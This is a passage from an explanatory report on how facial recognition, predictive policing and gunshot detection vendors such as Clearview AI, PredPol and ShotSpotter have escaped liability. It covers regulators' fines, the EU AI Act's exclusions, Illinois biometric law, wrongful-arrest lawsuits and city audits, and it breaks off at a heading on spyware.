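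Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, arguing that Clearview had ignored Europe's regulators. At the time, no regulator was known to have collected any money from its fines against Clearview. Unlike a fine on a company without European assets, a criminal case could put managers at personal risk if they travelled to Europe.

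Proops told the Upper Tribunal that it is usually futile to legislate for people who have no presence in the country. The judges replied that the GDPR expressly covers companies abroad, so her argument did not help Clearview's legal case. The unpaid fines suggest, however, that the law is hard to enforce against such companies.

A company with private customers could also ignore a European fine by staying out of Europe, but for most consumer businesses that would mean giving up a large market. Clearview can rely on sales to governments elsewhere, and American agencies have kept buying despite the European decisions. Its government customers may therefore protect it without any legal exemption, by making Europe commercially unimportant to it.

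The company has also been fighting privacy regulators in Canada. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* describes it as dividing its legal attention between appeal courts in Canada and Britain.

### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an exclusion similar to the one Clearview wanted, but for other vendors. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under Article 2(3), the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" carrying out the activity, so private vendors benefit as much as ministries.

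The Act excludes companies that sell targeting software only to armed forces or build analysis tools solely for an intelligence service. The exclusion does not mention police work, so a vendor of crime-prediction software or facial recognition for police forces must follow the Act, even though its customers are public bodies that deal with dangerous people.

The word "exclusively" matters to companies that serve both markets. The Act's recitals explain that a system sold for both a military and a civilian or law enforcement purpose falls under the Act, so its vendor must comply. An intelligence agency may still use that system for national security without following the Act itself. If an army later lends a purely military system to the police, whoever uses it for policing must ensure it complies. A vendor therefore has a reason to keep a military product separate, at least formally, from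 the version it offers to police.

Clearview would not qualify, because it sells to ordinary police forces. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has also banned AI systems that use Clearview's method, which is to build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The ban covers both selling and using such a system in the EU, with no exception for police customers. But Clearview sells elsewhere, so the ban mainly keeps it out of the European market. It does little to stop the company from collecting Europeans' faces for police in other countries, and the GDPR remains the main law against that.

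### Working for the government in Illinois

Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, requires a private company to get people's written consent before it collects their face geometry. Damages start at $1,000 for a negligent violation, which adds up quickly for a database of billions of pictures. Section 25(e) expressly exempts contractors, subcontractors and agents of state agencies and local governments, but only while they are "working for" those bodies.

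In March 2022, Clearview was facing a group of federal lawsuits in Chicago and asked Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman to reconsider her refusal to dismiss the claims under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The company argued that it had become a government contractor by dropping its private customers. The BIPA claims were still part of the case when the two sides agreed to settle after mediation in 2023, and the people bringing them were to receive the largest shares of the settlement.

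The argument was weak anyway. Dropping private customers could not undo the scraping Clearview did while it still had them. Section 25(e) also refers to "a State agency or local unit of government", which most naturally means public bodies in Illinois. On that reading, a contract with the FBI or police in Texas would not count.

An Illinois appeals court interpreted the exemption on 28 April 2026 in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services*. Cornerstone, a disability services provider, received between 60% and 73% of its revenue from the state's Department of Human Services. A former employee sued over its fingerprint time clocks, and the company argued that it was exempt as a government contractor. According to Perkins Coie's *BIPA's Government Contractor Exemption*, the court ruled that a contractor can have private customers and keep the exemption, but that the exemption covers only violations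 within the scope of the government work. Otherwise, a company with any government contract, however small, could ignore the Act in the rest of its business.

Cornerstone argued that this would be unworkable. A company with both kinds of work may well struggle to tell which contract an employee is working on when they clock in. The court replied that the wording was clear and that such policy concerns were not for judges.

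After *Thomas*, Clearview's decision to drop its private customers seems irrelevant, because doing so was neither necessary nor sufficient to claim the exemption. A court would need to ask which Illinois agency Clearview was working for when it scanned a particular face. The company could answer that every police customer pays for a searchable database, so building it is part of each contract. But it copies billions of faces before any agency asks about one of them, and it uses the same database for all its customers. The Upper Tribunal relied on the same sequence of events when it distinguished Clearview from foreign police, although under a very different law.

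The Illinois exemption is more generous than the *Boyle* defence in one way, because the contractor does not have to prove that the government approved precise specifications. It is also easier to qualify for than the AI Act's exclusion, since a contractor can have private customers too.

### A settlement that left police sales open

The ACLU and other groups had sued Clearview separately in an Illinois state court in 2020, and the parties settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to a permanent nationwide ban on giving most businesses and other private buyers access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years, and to stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. It did not admit breaking the law.

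In the agreement, the ACLU obtained a temporary ban on sales to Illinois police, even though Section 25(e) might have protected those sales. Federal agencies and police in the other 49 states could keep buying. Clearview had told Judge Coleman two months earlier that it no longer had private customers, so the nationwide ban mostly stopped it from returning to a business it had already left.

Clearview also tried to keep Illinois residents out of its searches by blocking photographs with location data from Illinois and no longer creating vectors from images whose web addresses contained words such as "Chicago". But according to findings quoted by the Upper Tribunal, the company estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data. A photograph of a Chicago teacher on a friend's travel blog would probably get through both filters.

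### Paying victims with a share of the company

Settlement talks in the federal lawsuits failed in 2022 because Clearview could not afford the large immediate payments the plaintiffs wanted. Under the eventual settlement, the people in Clearview's database would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company, as of September 2023, if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. The plaintiffs' lawyers valued the stake at about $52 million. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

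*Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick) describes how the lawyers divided the money. Each person in the Illinois group would get ten shares, each person in the California, New York and Virginia groups five, and everybody else in the country one. None of the eight original plaintiffs' representatives accepted the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four new ones, all from the states whose groups would get more shares.

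Judge Coleman approved the settlement in 2025, but two members of the nationwide group, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court set the approval aside and sent the case back to the trial court. Differences in state law could justify unequal payments, but no one with their own lawyer had negotiated solely for the people who were to get one share. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* quotes the court as calling the outcome for those people "meager".

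Weissman and Claypool had also objected that the deal did not require Clearview to change its conduct and that nobody could know what the stake would be worth. The appeals court rejected both objections, so the parties could agree to a similar payment again if each group has its own representative and lawyer.

This form of compensation would give the victims a financial interest in Clearview's success. The ACLU settlement excludes most private buyers, so the company's revenue has to come mainly from governments. In September 2025 ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, signed a contract with Clearview worth about $3.75 million, and in early 2026 Customs and Border Protection agreed to pay $225,000 for a year's access. If the settlement's cash option had applied to all the revenue from the ICE contract, it would have added $637,500 to the victims' payout.

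## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition: who is sued

Clearview's privacy cases concerned everyone whose picture the company had copied. Far fewer Americans have been jailed because facial recognition software misidentified them. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen known wrongful arrests. Most of the people who went to court over their arrests sued the police but not the software company.

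### From a bank to a federal court

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, relied on facial recognition to identify a person caught on a bank's camera presenting a fraudulent cheque. The software matched the image to Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police arrested and jailed him in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank at the time. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint cites a police department policy that treats a match only as an investigative lead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

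Simple arithmetic explains the policy. Suppose a database holds 10 million people, and the software wrongly reports a strong match for one stranger in a million. A single search will return about ten innocent people as strong matches. If the offender is also in the database, only one of the eleven matches is right; otherwise all of them are wrong. A high score doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how similar two pictures are, not how likely they are to show the same person.

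On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's suit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. A warrant often helps an officer because a judge has approved the arrest, but Meredith saw "good reason" to think no judge would have issued this one if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

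Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet tested the evidence. Unlike GEO Group, he may also be able to appeal before trial, because courts treat qualified immunity as an immunity from suit. ID Tech's account of the ruling does not name the company that made the software.

### Ten lawsuits and one vendor

Press reports and court papers identify at least some of the defendants in ten lawsuits over arrests that followed a mistaken match.

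| Plaintiff | Police involved | Officers or officials sued | Public bodies sued | Vendor sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | Detective | City | None reported |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Detective, police chief | City | None reported |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Detective | City | None reported |
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Several officials | Town, police department | None reported |
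| Kylese Perryman | Bloomington, Minnesota | Several officers, county staff | City, county | None reported |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Detective, sheriff | Sheriff's office, through the sheriff | None reported |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Two officers | City, two sheriffs | None reported |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky | Detective | None reported | None reported |
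| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | None reported | City | None reported |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | None reported | Arresting agency | Amazon Web Services |

Only Gatlin is known to have sued a vendor. This count is approximate because some suits get no press coverage and plaintiffs can add defendants later, as Gatlin did. Lipps, for example, filed her $10 million claim only recently (Charles, 2026, *Tennessee Woman Sues For $10M After False AI Facial Recognition Match*).

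St. Louis police arrested Gatlin after software matched him to a grainy, distant image of a masked suspect. He spent 17 months in jail, according to The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged*, or about two years, according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026). His amended complaint makes product liability claims over Amazon's Rekognition software. Such claims hold a maker responsible for a defective product. No court is known to have ruled on his claims.

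Amazon points to its terms of service, which forbid police to use the software in criminal investigations, rather than to its government customers, as Clearview and NSO did. That could support a defence that the police misused the product. But in many states a maker is still responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, and Amazon had sold Rekognition to police forces before it suspended such sales in 2020. Gatlin may also have to persuade the court that software running on Amazon's computers is a product rather than a service.

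Other plaintiffs have sued people besides the arresting officer, but not the software vendor. In a complaint filed by the ACLU of Minnesota (2023), Perryman also sued unnamed Hennepin County employees who operated the facial recognition software. Dillon sued the city, two officers and two sheriffs, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* (2026). One of the sheriffs is the Pinellas County sheriff, whose office runs the search system that produced the match.

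Complaints still targeted the police when a private company supplied the match. According to a letter from the ACLU (2026), a bank's fraud investigator told a detective in Maryland that an alert using facial recognition had suggested Kimberlee Williams as a possible match. She spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland. ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* describes three administrative complaints, all against police departments. Her case is not in the table because those complaints are not lawsuits.

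### What Detroit agreed to change

Robert Williams's arrest in January 2020 was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after facial recognition. Detroit police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded cell. He sued the detective, the city and its police chief, and they settled in 2024, according to Open Casebook's *Excerpts from the Amended Complaint in Williams v. City of Detroit*. The payment was $300,000, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on legal claims over automated systems.

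The settlement also bars Detroit police from arresting someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The second restriction matters because the software searches a large database for the face most like the suspect's. A witness who then sees that face beside a few ordinary ones will tend to pick it even if the person is innocent, so the line-up is only partly independent of the match.

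Detroit also agreed to review earlier cases in which it had used facial recognition to obtain arrest warrants. These changes probably protect more people than the payment does, and a lawsuit against the vendor alone could not have secured them. But the vendor was not a party to the settlement, so it took on no duty to test or redesign anything.

### Why the company is seldom in court

Contracts, manuals and police policies commonly describe a match as an investigative lead. The Michigan State Police, which ran the search in Robert Williams's case, warned Detroit in capital letters that the result was not probable cause for an arrest. Such a warning lets the vendor argue that it never promised an identification. A similar policy can also protect a city, because federal civil rights law makes a city liable only when its own policy or custom caused the violation. That leaves the detective who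 ignored the policy as the easiest person to sue.

Plaintiffs strengthen the vendor's defence when they build their case against the officer. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in the Williams case argues that everyone accepts a match is not probable cause. It adds that the software is unreliable for Black people and for photographs that are grainy, badly lit or show a face turned from the camera. If these weaknesses are well known, the detective has less excuse for relying on the match, but the vendor can more easily say that its customer understood the risk.

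A vendor can also dispute causation by arguing that later human decisions, especially the detective's, broke the chain between its software's error and the arrest. An analyst may choose a candidate from the software's results, a detective adopts the name, a witness may look at photographs and a judge signs a warrant. But a later person's mistake generally does not break the chain if it was reasonably foreseeable, and after more than a dozen publicised arrests, vendors can foresee that some detectives will trust a match too much. Vagle (2026) argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that AI tools encourage people to defer to them instead of using their own professional judgement.

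The law also makes it easier to sue the police than the vendor. The main federal civil rights statute, Section 1983, applies to people who act under the authority of state law. An officer making an arrest does, but a company that licensed the software usually does not, unless a court accepts something like Crawford and Schultz's proposal to treat some AI vendors as state actors. Plaintiffs who win under Section 1983 can also recover their lawyers' fees. A lawyer who adds the vendor usually has to bring a separate claim under state injury law and pay experts to examine the software.

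Those experts would have little data to rely on. Laboratories test facial recognition on prepared sets of photographs, but police forces rarely publish how often their own searches lead to the wrong person. In June 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, informally estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone, but this was not a measured error rate. An agency's settings also affect the result. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) explains that a lower threshold produces more alerts but also more mistaken identifications. A vendor could therefore blame a bad match on its customer's settings.

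Some plaintiffs struggle to establish whose software the police used. Parks's lawyer first said it was Clearview's and later changed that account, according to The Daily Beast's *New Jersey Man Sues Police*. People facing criminal charges have a similar problem. In 2026, a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered prosecutors to disclose more about Clearview's role in an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*.

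### Is the officer the right defendant anyway?

Vendors could reply that the plaintiffs have sued the right person. The officer has the warning and the power to arrest, and can often check a match easily. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Hoodline (2026) reports that his lawyers say investigators also had licence plate data showing no trace of him and did not disclose it when they sought the warrant. Craig told Detroit's police commissioners that the detective in Robert Williams's case had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

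If these accounts are accurate, the officers deserved to be sued. The vendors may also be at fault, since more than one party can be responsible for an injury. When users keep ignoring a warning on a dangerous machine, we expect its maker to consider fitting a guard. A facial recognition company could reject poor images, or require an officer to record other evidence before the system releases a name. It could also stop showing scores that look like probabilities. In Dillon's case, a sergeant passed on the result as "a 93% match on facial features", and the complaint alleges that the lead detective treated it as nearly certain.

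Nobody knows whether such changes would have prevented these arrests, since no court has heard evidence on this. The changes might also make the police miss some useful leads. But the case for suing only the officer depends on whether the officer can be held liable. If Meredith had granted Kilmer immunity, Osorio could have lost his claim for damages against the only defendant identified in ID Tech's report. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, raised a similar concern about governmental immunity in Parks's suit.

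### A pharmacy chain in place of the police

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to alert staff when a suspected shoplifter came in. According to the commission's complaint, the chain used poor images and never properly tested the system's accuracy. One person's entry in the database set off more than 900 alerts in less than a week, in more than 130 shops across the country. Staff followed and accused innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl.

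Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. It had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. The FTC had examined the whole programme, including how Rite Aid chose, tested and monitored the technology, whereas a wrongful-arrest suit usually focuses on one investigation. Detroit could keep using its software under stricter rules, while Rite Aid, which had stopped using its system in 2020, was barred from the technology for five years. The private user therefore faced the harsher remedy, although the FTC's consumer protection powers are designed for businesses, not police forces.

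Rite Aid's suppliers fared much like police suppliers. The FTC described two vendors in its complaint but charged neither. It noted that one had disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and treated the disclaimer as a reason for Rite Aid to have been more careful. These vendors went unpunished even though their customer was private, which suggests that a vendor's distance from the final decision protects it whether the user is a shop or a police force. Police in Texas arrested Harvey Murphy after a face match that he blamed on retailers, and he similarly sued Macy's and the parent company of Sunglass Hut.

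Rite Aid, however, was a user of facial recognition, so its punishment doesn't show how the FTC would have treated a company that sold the technology to shops. In December 2024, the FTC accused one such seller, IntelliVision, of claiming without adequate support that its software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to misrepresent its software's accuracy. As in its action against Evolv, a weapons scanner company whose customers included public schools, the FTC challenged the vendor's advertising and did not have to show that the product had caused anyone's arrest.

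## PredPol and ShotSpotter: police customers, secrecy and evidence of performance

A court can decide a wrongful-arrest suit without considering how often the product behind the arrest is right. Outsiders have tried to measure the accuracy of PredPol and ShotSpotter, which many American police forces bought. They could do so largely because the buyers were public bodies, although some also withheld data.

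PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, sold software that forecast where crimes would occur. It used a police force's past crime reports to produce a daily list of boxes on a map, each about 500 feet square, with the type of crime expected there and the shift when it was likely. Officers would patrol the boxes and, in theory, deter offenders by being seen. The forecasts didn't account for crimes that victims never reported, because those crimes were missing from the data.

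ShotSpotter detects gunfire with microphones mounted around a city. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. With several microphones, software can calculate where the sound came from. It also estimates whether the noise was a gunshot or something else, such as a firework, and a reviewer listens to the recording before the police get an alert. SoundThinking, the company that sells the system, was once also called ShotSpotter.

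### Forecasts for Plainfield

Reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that covers technology, found PredPol forecasts for dozens of cities on an unprotected server linked from the Los Angeles police website. To test the forecasts, they also needed to know where officers had patrolled, because when no crime occurred in a forecast area, the forecast might have been wrong or a patrol might have deterred the crime. They asked 38 police forces for this information, but only the force in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough.

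The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examines 23,760 forecasts that PredPol made for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The reporters removed the 129 forecast boxes that a patrol had visited and compared the rest with the city's crime reports. They counted a forecast as correct if somebody reported the predicted type of crime in the box during the predicted shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet square to allow for imprecise addresses, which favoured the software.

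Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 forecasts were correct, or less than 0.5%. The success rate was about 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722) and about 0.1% for burglary. The software also missed most reported crimes of the types it forecast, predicting 34 of 336.

These percentages are low partly because serious crimes are rare. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 of the enlarged boxes. It had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, so a box picked at random for one shift would have matched one of them about 0.05% of the time. PredPol's predictions matched about twelve times as often. The Markup's comment that PredPol was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map therefore seems too harsh for those crimes, though it is closer to the truth for burglary, where the software did two or three times as well as chance.

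But police officers don't patrol at random. Crime clusters on a few blocks, so anyone who knows the worst corners of a city can do better than chance at predicting where it will happen. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. The Plainfield test did not compare the software with officers' own guesses, and it covered one small city for less than a year. It also relied on reported crime, which leaves out more than half of all offences.

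Plainfield had paid $20,500 for its first year. Captain David Guarino told the reporters that the force got rid of the software because it rarely, if ever, used it. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), none of the 37 other police forces could name an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. National associations of prosecutors and defence lawyers could not recall a trial over one. This helps explain why PredPol avoided the kind of lawsuit that police forces faced over facial recognition. A person stopped in an area PredPol had flagged would have struggled to prove that the software had sent the officer there.

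Geolitica closed at the end of 2023 without answering The Markup's questions. SoundThinking hired its engineers, took over its customers and was buying some of its intellectual property, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

### What police find after an alert

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that sent Chicago police to a location between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises the figure to 10.9%. For 2.1% of the alerts, there was a matching record of an investigatory stop, in which an officer briefly detains somebody on suspicion. The inspectors found another 1,366 stop reports that seemed to involve ShotSpotter but matched no alert, so the true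 share of alerts that led to stops may be higher.

They also found that some officers had cited frequent alerts in a neighbourhood as a reason to stop or pat down someone there. If some of those alerts were false, officers were using errors to justify stopping or patting down people who had no connection to the alerts.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects to critics who treat the other 90% as false alarms. A gunman may pick up the shell casings or fire a revolver, which leaves none behind, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. Officers may arrive late or search for only a few minutes. The company is right. Police would find an empty street after many real shootings and after a firework, so the 9.1% is a minimum for the share of real gunfire, not an estimate of it. Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general, had herself said the study was about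 "operational value" and not technological accuracy.

SoundThinking's own figures have the opposite weakness. The company, citing the analytics firm Edgeworth, puts its false positive rate at 0.5% across all customers. A spokesperson told Fox News that an independent audit had found 97% accuracy "based on feedback from more than 120 customers" (*Chicago inspector general criticizes $33 million ShotSpotter system*). An officer who finds nothing usually cannot tell whether the alert was wrong, so a measure that depends on customers' complaints will miss most false alerts of this kind.

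The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) announced an audit by Brad Lander, then the city's chief financial officer. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded, and could not determine whether the other 771 were gunfire. The share of that month's alerts that were real gunfire could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%. Testers could narrow that range by setting off guns and fireworks at known places and times without warning the company's reviewers.

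The auditors counted hundreds of officer hours a month spent on unconfirmed alerts. SoundThinking accused them of using the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reports, but officers spend those hours whether or not anybody fired a gun. New York will struggle to decide whether this time is well spent because, according to the New York City Comptroller's (2024) summary of the audit, its police did not analyse or publish comprehensive data on the system.

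### A target the vendor could meet

The same auditors found that ShotSpotter had met its performance targets in New York, but those targets focused on shootings the system missed, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. The contract set no penalty for false alerts, which gave the company a reason to report doubtful noises.

Suppose a district has 100 shootings in a month, and the system detects 95 of them but also sends 400 alerts about fireworks and car exhausts. It would meet a 90% detection target, but only 95 of its 495 alerts, or 19%, would be correct. SoundThinking says it guarantees 90% accuracy and faces significant financial penalties if it falls short. This guarantee is of little use to a city unless the contract counts false alerts as well as missed shots.

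The police force, as the buyer, had agreed to this definition of success, so the vendor had a good defense against any complaint about breach of contract. The auditors could only recommend a better definition next time.

SoundThinking's stronger argument is that its alerts help police find gunshot victims. According to the company's own analysis, ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to more than 800 victims whom nobody had reported to 911 during the inspector general's study period. Larry Snelling, who became the city's police superintendent in 2023, also said the system helped officers save lives. But we can't tell from the number of victims found how many would have died without the alerts, and Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics.

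Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, found that homicides in the areas that used to have sensors fell by about 32% between 1 January and 22 September 2025, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. Fatal shootings across the city fell by almost the same proportion over the whole year. The areas that lost ShotSpotter therefore did not obviously do worse than the rest, despite predictions of a wave of violence. This rough comparison cannot rule out that a few more victims would have survived if the system had stayed on.

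### How police custom kept information from outsiders

Under its standard contracts, ShotSpotter owned the gunfire data and licensed it to police forces, so a city could tell a journalist that it had no right to release the records. Police forces also refused requests without a vendor's involvement. When The Markup asked for patrol data, most replied that they had none or that it was not public.

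Vendors and police have both relied on trade secrecy. ShotSpotter has treated its classification method as a trade secret, and in 2022 the Chicago Reader reported that a Cook County judge had held the company in contempt for refusing to give defence lawyers documents they had subpoenaed. Disclosure only to lawyers and experts, an option WhatsApp also had, would protect a vendor's legitimate interest in keeping its source code from competitors and still let a defendant challenge evidence that might put him in prison. Any vendor can claim a trade secret, but the claim does more damage when the customer is the police, because the person who needs the information is then a defendant in a criminal case.

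New York police tried out predictive software from several companies, including PredPol. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked for records of the trials, the police made a similar objection on the vendors' behalf, arguing that releasing the records would reveal trade secrets. The Brennan Center sued under the state's public-records law, and in December 2017 a judge ordered the police to hand over many of the documents.

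Police officers also helped to sell the products. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location and wrote, "I love our successes." Guarino told The Markup that he did not know of the incident or how Brown had reached that conclusion. SF Weekly reported in 2013 that some early PredPol contracts offered police forces a lower price in return for promoting the software to others. Such an endorsement influences other police chiefs and makes the force that gave it less likely to publish a bad result later.

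In July 2021 the news outlet Vice reported that ShotSpotter's analysts had altered alerts at the request of police, citing court papers that included the case of Michael Williams, a Chicago man. ShotSpotter sued Vice for defamation that October, arguing that the reports falsely accused it of fabricating evidence. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022. The legal claim did not depend on ShotSpotter having government customers, but the company wanted to protect its reputation with them. Even a failed suit can make a smaller publication hesitate to run a similar story.

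Some purchases also went ahead with little public debate. In December 2020 Chicago extended its $33 million ShotSpotter contract, well before the term ended and eight months before the inspector general reported. Chicago Appleseed, which campaigned against the system, criticized the lack of transparency in the city's extensions in *Looking Forward to the End of Chicago’s Contract with ShotSpotter*. Grants from the federal government or a police charity can also limit debate, because a police force that does not need the city's money may not need a council vote to start a trial.

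Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 to prevent this. It requires the police to publish a detailed report at least 14 days before any public hearing on new surveillance technology. Residents' lawyers later sued, saying that the police had published their ShotSpotter report only in October 2022, months after the council began discussing an expansion (Michigan Public, 2022).

### Michael Williams sues Chicago

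On 31 May 2020, Williams, who was about 65, gave a lift to a neighbour, Safarian Herring, during a night of unrest in Chicago. A bullet killed Herring. Williams said it had come through the car's open window, but police concluded from a ShotSpotter alert that Williams had fired it inside the car. They arrested him in August, and he spent about 11 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

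In its *Amended Complaint* (2022) for Williams and others, the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation, accuses the police of ignoring ShotSpotter's known limits. The system had first classified the noise as fireworks and given a badly wrong street address. Its maker did not guarantee that it would detect shots fired inside vehicles, and the company's contract with Chicago included a warning about this.

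The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the city, its police superintendent and about twenty officers as defendants, but not SoundThinking. As in the facial recognition cases, the vendor's warnings shifted apparent blame from the vendor to the officers.

Williams and the other plaintiffs, who included Lucy Parsons Labs, a group that campaigns on surveillance, sued for money and for a court order to stop Chicago from using ShotSpotter. The request for that order might have forced a court to examine how well the system worked. But early in 2023 Judge Ronald Guzman put off the exchange of evidence on whether the city's own policies had caused the violations, while the claims against individual officers went ahead. That May another judge adopted the defendants' version of a confidentiality order.

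Chicago had already switched the system off when the case ended in March 2026. Williams accepted the city's offer of a $500,000 judgment, which included no finding that his claims were valid. Aldermen did not vote on the payment because the rule requiring city council approval of settlements above $100,000 did not cover offers of judgment. Chicago had also agreed in August 2025 to pay $90,000 to two men who said police had wrongly stopped them because of ShotSpotter alerts.

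SoundThinking paid nothing under the judgment and did not have to change its product or disclose how it works. In a statement on the case, SoundThinking (2026) said that its system "identifies gunfire, not individuals" and that police and prosecutors alone decide whom to arrest and charge. It added that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter. The company also claimed credit for Williams's release, because it had told prosecutors that the system was not designed to detect shots inside a closed car and that the recordings did not support their theory.

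If that account is right, the company did more than its contract required, and its warning may have freed an innocent man. The account also suggests that the company could see the mistake when it looked at the case. SoundThinking says it normally gets involved only when prosecutors, defence lawyers or courts ask. A vendor that knows police are using its alerts as evidence in murder cases could check those cases routinely, but the outcome of the lawsuit doesn't require SoundThinking to start doing so.

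### Audits, councils and voters

Most of the evidence against these products came from city auditors and public records. New York City's comptroller could also refuse to register a contract, a power that no private auditor has. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* reports that Lander used this power on an extension that would have raised the annual fee to $85,097 per square mile. Lander objected mainly that the police had broken the city's procurement rules, so the office did not need to prove that the system was inaccurate.

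Public scrutiny did not directly end either product, though. An inspector general in Los Angeles reported in 2019 that poor data made it impossible to tell whether PredPol had reduced crime there. The police dropped it in April 2020, but their chief attributed the decision to the cost of the pandemic.

Chicago's decision on ShotSpotter was openly political. Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending the contract, on which the city had spent more than $53 million since August 2018, according to City Bureau. Johnson called the system unreliable and blamed it for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot while responding to an alert in 2021. The city council voted twice to keep ShotSpotter. It also tried to let Police Superintendent Snelling sign a contract without the mayor, but Snelling, whom the mayor could dismiss, did not openly defy him.

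*Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) reports that a little over 72% of voters sided with the council on 3 November 2026, backing a nonbinding call to bring gunshot detection back. They were entitled to disagree with the inspector general, who had found only that the available data did not demonstrate the system's value. People who live with frequent shootings may reasonably accept many wasted police trips for the sake of one victim found in time. But the vote also means that years of unfavourable audits had not turned the public against the product.

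### Where police still use it

SoundThinking could win back Chicago as a customer, because it is one of nine companies the city has asked to propose a ShotSpotter replacement that would cover the whole city and report gunfire within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. WTTW News wrote that it was unclear whether any existing system could do this. The city picked a preferred vendor but signed no contract, and in late October 2026 it announced a separate trial in six police districts without naming the supplier. On 18 November the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

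Other cities have kept paying. Detroit's council renewed its contract in June by five votes to four, despite concerns about privacy and the $2.1 million cost, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Gardner Lara (2026) reported in *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal* that the council in Springfield, Illinois, was due to consider a three-year, $1.1 million renewal in October, after taking it off the agenda the month before. Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract by early December, although Buchanan (2026) notes in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that there is limited data to show the technology is effective.

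The ShotSpotter contract in New Bedford, Massachusetts, had expired by August. *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all* (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026) reported that the microphones were still on while the city and the company negotiated a new contract.

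## Paragon and Intellexa: spyware investigated by governments that buy it

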